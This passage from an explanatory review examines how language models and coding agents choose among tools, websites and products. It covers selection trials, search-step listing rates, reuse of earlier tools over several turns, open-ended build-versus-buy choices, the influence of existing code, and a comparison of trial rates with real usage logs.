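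The preference also led models to choose worse items. When an item from a favoured website met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured one, and the model chose only one of the two, it chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the websites reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. These are medians across models and domains. The researchers had classified the websites using the same searches, so unmeasured qualities of the items could contribute to the gap, a problem the relabelling test does not have.

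A preference should also hold when the question changes. *How Language Models Learn Taste* found that the brand a model names first is often not the one it chooses when asked differently. For snacks, the most common answer changed from Doritos to KIND. If the favourite depends on the question, "the model prefers Doritos" is too broad.

By these standards, Wang and Faghih and colleagues measured responses to text, since their tools had no identity beyond their listings. *BiasBusters* found strong, repeatable favourites among real tools, but its name tests give little evidence that the models preferred the products themselves. The evidence for a preference is better for websites than for tools.

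A tool study could support the claim that a model prefers one tool by combining the name swap with full information about both tools and several kinds of request. It could then make the favoured tool worse in steps, for example by lowering its limit further below what the task needs, until the model picked each tool equally often. The size of that handicap would measure how strongly the model prefers the tool, which a selection rate between equal tools cannot do.

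## Do measured rates carry over to agents at work?

In a head-to-head trial, the experimenter chooses which tools to list, the conversation starts with the request, and the trial ends when the model names a tool. An agent at work usually gets its list from a search program. It may have already called one of the tools, it sees what each call returns, and the project it is working on may already use a competing tool. It can also do the job without any tool. A tool that wins 75% of trials may therefore get a very different share of an agent's calls.

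### Being found before being picked

*The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a case in which 58 tool definitions used about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read a single request. When a search step shortens such a list, a tool's share of requests depends on two rates:

share of requests that go to the tool = chance that the search step lists it × chance that the model picks it when it is listed

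Suppose calder_forecast wins 75% of trials against norvane_forecast, but the search step lists Calder for only 40% of weather requests and Norvane for 90%. If the step finds each tool independently, and the model always calls a tool that has no rival on the list, the requests divide like this:

| Tools on the list | Share of requests | Go to Calder | Go to Norvane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | 27% | 9% |
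| Only Calder | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Only Norvane | 54% | 0% | 54% |
| Neither | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 31% | 63% |

Calder beats Norvane three times out of four but gets half as many calls, because it is on the list for only 40% of requests. When Calder is listed, the model picks it 77.5% of the time, so it gets 31% of all requests (40% × 77.5%). The 77.5% is above 75% because Calder is sometimes the only tool listed. Raising Calder's rate against Norvane by 20 points, to 95%, would give it 38% of requests, while raising its chance of being listed by 20 points, to 60%, would give it 46.5%.

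Both steps use the same listing, and a change that helps in one may hurt in the other. Many search steps rank tools by how closely the listing matches the request in meaning. Praise that has nothing to do with the weather could weaken that match, so a tool might win more trials and still get fewer calls. Measuring separately how often the search returns a tool and how often the model picks it would reveal this. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports both rates for the right tool in a catalogue of cloud-management tools, where the search step returns 15 candidates. An experimenter comparing equivalent tools would need to know how often the search returns each one.

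The tool list can also change during a task. In *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), a filter rebuilds the list before each step and can leave out tools whose inputs the agent does not have yet. A tool may then have several alternatives at one step and none at the next.

### Earlier calls and their results

*Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces TBMT, a benchmark for measuring tool choice over several turns of a conversation. Models tended to reuse tools they had already called, even after other exchanges with the user, and this sometimes led them to call the wrong tool. Altering a small fraction of a model's neurons reduced this bias while preserving the model's ability to call tools.

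Reuse is often reasonable, since a tool that worked once will probably work again. But it makes the calls within a conversation depend on one another. Suppose a model picks the target 60% of the time on the first call. On each later call, it repeats its previous choice with probability 0.8 and otherwise chooses afresh at the same 60%. The target still gets 60% of all calls, but most conversations use one tool much more than the others. One hundred conversations of ten calls each would contain 1,000 calls but estimate the 60% only about as precisely as 184 independent trials. If the model never switched, they would be equivalent to only 100. The experimenter should therefore treat the conversation as the unit of analysis, or start a new conversation for each trial.

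Reuse can also shift the average. If only Calder offers past weather, and users often begin by asking about last week, the model has a good reason to call Calder first and may then keep using it for forecasts. Trials that contain only a forecast request would miss this. To measure it, an experimenter could assign the first tool at random and offer both tools on the next turn.

A tool's output can also affect which tool the agent ends up using. Suppose the model calls Calder first for 75% of jobs and Norvane first for the rest. Calder fails 40% of the time, and the agent then switches to Norvane, which always works. Calder completes 45% of the jobs and Norvane 55%, even though Calder's selection rate is 75%.

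*Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) points out that an agent can instead give up after one failed attempt, before it reaches a useful tool. The paper proposes a method called BRIA, in which the agent tries candidates separately and adopts only the results it needs. With such an agent, a tool could receive many calls and still contribute little to the finished work.

An agent may also carry over information from earlier conversations. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found that personal preferences in an agent's long-term memory, such as a concern with cost, changed the inputs of tool calls where those preferences did not apply. They did not study the choice between tools, but memory could plausibly affect that too.

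### Asking without a list

A developer who tells a coding agent to add a database gives it no list of tools to choose from. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, a study for the research company Amplifying, Ong and Vikati (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on such requests 2,430 times in four newly started software projects. The prompts covered 20 kinds of tool, from payments to testing, with five wordings for each kind, and none named a product. Three models answered every prompt three times, and the researchers reset the project after each answer.

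The agent could answer in any form, so a separate Claude Code agent read each response to extract one main tool. It identified a main tool in 2,073 responses (85.3%). In many of the other 357, the original agent replied sensibly by asking a clarifying question (136) or asking for permissions (68). Extracting only one tool also loses information. In the published example, the agent recommends the PostgreSQL database together with Drizzle, a library for working with databases, but only Drizzle counts as the pick. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that having Claude Code judge its own answers could introduce bias.

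The most common result was that the agent wrote its own code instead of choosing a product, which it did in 252 of the 2,073 picks (12%). When the researchers reread 50 of these responses, they judged about 80% to be genuine cases of building from scratch and the rest ambiguous.

A product's rate can change several times over depending on whether custom code and responses without a pick are counted. Of 135 responses about feature flags (switches that turn parts of an app on and off), 80 contained a pick. Of those picks, 55 were custom code and 17 were LaunchDarkly, a commercial service. LaunchDarkly's rate is therefore about 13% of all responses, but 68% of the picks that weren't custom code.

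| Denominator | LaunchDarkly's rate |
|---|---|
| All 135 responses | 12.6% |
| The 80 responses with a pick | 21.3% |
| The 25 picks other than custom code | 68% |

The 68% is closest to what a trial with a list of products would measure, because such a list doesn't include custom code as an option. But the 25 responses behind it are not a random sample, since they include only cases where the agent had already decided against writing the code itself. None of the three rates can be compared with the share expected by chance, because an open set has no fixed number of options.

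Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, repeats the survey with two newer models. Claude Fable 5 made a pick in 761 of its 810 responses (94%). Custom code made up 21.4% of its picks and 20.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 11.0–13.7% for the three earlier models. The February report gives lower figures for those earlier models, 9.5–11.4%, because it divides by all responses instead of by picks. As a share of picks, custom code rose 7.7 points from Opus 4.6 to Fable. Comparing Fable's 21.4% with February's 11.4% for Opus 4.6 would overstate the rise as 10 points.

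Amplifying attributes the increase to the newer generation of models, since both rose by about the same amount. This is plausible, but the company tested the earlier models in February and the newer ones in June, so changes to Claude Code may also have contributed.

The wording of a request can also widen or narrow the set of options. Twelve of Fable's 45 feature-flag picks were PostHog, a rival of LaunchDarkly, and nine of those 12 came from a prompt that asked which service to use. Rates also depend on how the analyst groups the answers. In authentication (the code that handles logging in), custom code made up 64% of Fable's picks, but the most common type of custom solution made up only 20%.

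Open-ended trials can reveal drawbacks of a product that don't show up when a model picks from a list. According to one response, Fable wrote its own login code because Supabase, a hosted service, needed an account that only the user could create. It designed the code so that Supabase could replace it later. Fable named a product as a future replacement in 53 of its 163 custom solutions, so a product that isn't picked at first may still be adopted when the project grows.

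Amplifying (2026) sells measurements of when coding agents choose a customer's product, and advice based on the results. It benefits when software companies believe these choices matter, so independent replication would be valuable. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla et al., 2026) registers a related controlled experiment to test whether a project's settings change how often an agent writes its own code. The researchers plan to classify each choice by checking whether the finished code imports an outside library, so that no model has to interpret the agent's reply.

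### When the project already has a pattern

Agents are unusually free to choose in newly started projects. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how existing code changes an agent's choices. They asked four coding agents, two based on Claude models and two on OpenAI models, to add a function to a small web application. Six details, such as whether an identifier is a number or text, could each be handled in two ways that would pass the same tests.

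The researchers first removed all the existing code that could serve as an example. For each detail, all four agents then favoured the same version, and they chose it in 359 of 360 runs. When the researchers restored the examples but changed them all to use the other version, the agents followed the examples in 359 of 360 runs. One favourite, a way of looking up labels, fell from 59 of 60 runs to none.

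A near-unanimous preference can therefore vanish when the context changes. This is partly because the instructions asked the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, as many real projects do. The agents were also choosing between coding styles, not between tools or providers. Still, an agent that finds one email service used throughout a project has a similar reason to keep using it, even if it would pick another from a neutral list.

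Adoption depended heavily on where the examples were. When three files dealing with the same part of the application used the less favoured version and three files for a neighbouring part did not, the agents adopted it in 96% of runs. When the two groups were swapped, they adopted it in 4%. For the labels, where the agents' preference was reversed, the researchers counted adoption of the favoured version instead. In one setting, moving two examples to different files changed adoption from 0 of 15 runs to 15 of 15.

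Written rules were more reliable than examples. Zhu and colleagues made all the existing code conflict with a chosen version, then told two of the agents to use that version anyway for two of the details. The agents did so in 59 of 60 runs when a rule stated that the instruction took priority, and in 38 of 60 when they had only a code example. In four open-source projects, adding a rule to the standing instructions that the agent loads at the start raised success from 0 of 120 runs to 117. If tool choices respond the same way, one line naming a company's approved provider could outweigh any difference in the listings.

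### Comparing trials with usage records

Trials with and without a list measure different things, so a tool can do well in one and badly in the other.

| | Trial with a list | Open-ended trial |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The tools on the list | Any product, custom code or a question |
| What counts as a pick | The tool name in the call | The main choice that a reader or program extracts |
| A tool the model has never met | Can win on its listing | Has almost no chance unless the agent searches for it |
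| Best suited to | Testing listings and comparing rivals | Finding out which products an agent uses unprompted |

Usage records could show which kind of trial better predicts real choices, but the available records are hard to compare with either kind. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 sets of code changes that agents proposed to public projects. The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries, far more than one would expect from the narrow preferences seen in earlier prompt tests. Twist and Zhang suggest that the project's context and the agents' greater autonomy encourage broader use.

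Much of that variety may come from the projects themselves. The changes covered 1,832 projects, and only 1.3% of the changes added a new dependency, meaning an outside library that the project did not already list. In JavaScript and TypeScript, nine of 7,480 changes did. Most imports therefore reflect libraries that someone had already chosen, and there are few records of new choices.

Download counts have a similar limitation. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) matched 3,854 MCP servers to download figures, but a download shows only that someone installed a server, not that a model called it. If a user installs only one weather server, the model has no alternative to pick, so every call reflects the user's choice of server.

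Session logs are more promising. *SWE-chat* has collected 6,000 real coding sessions containing 355,000 tool calls. To allow a comparison with selection rates, such logs would need to include the tool listings the model saw, their order, the earlier turns and the exact model version. An experimenter could then run trials with the same lists, predict each tool's share of the calls, and compare the predictions with the log. Restricting the comparison to moments when at least two suitable tools were available would separate the model's choices from the user's. None of these studies makes that comparison, so the gap between a tool's selection rate and its share of real calls is unknown.
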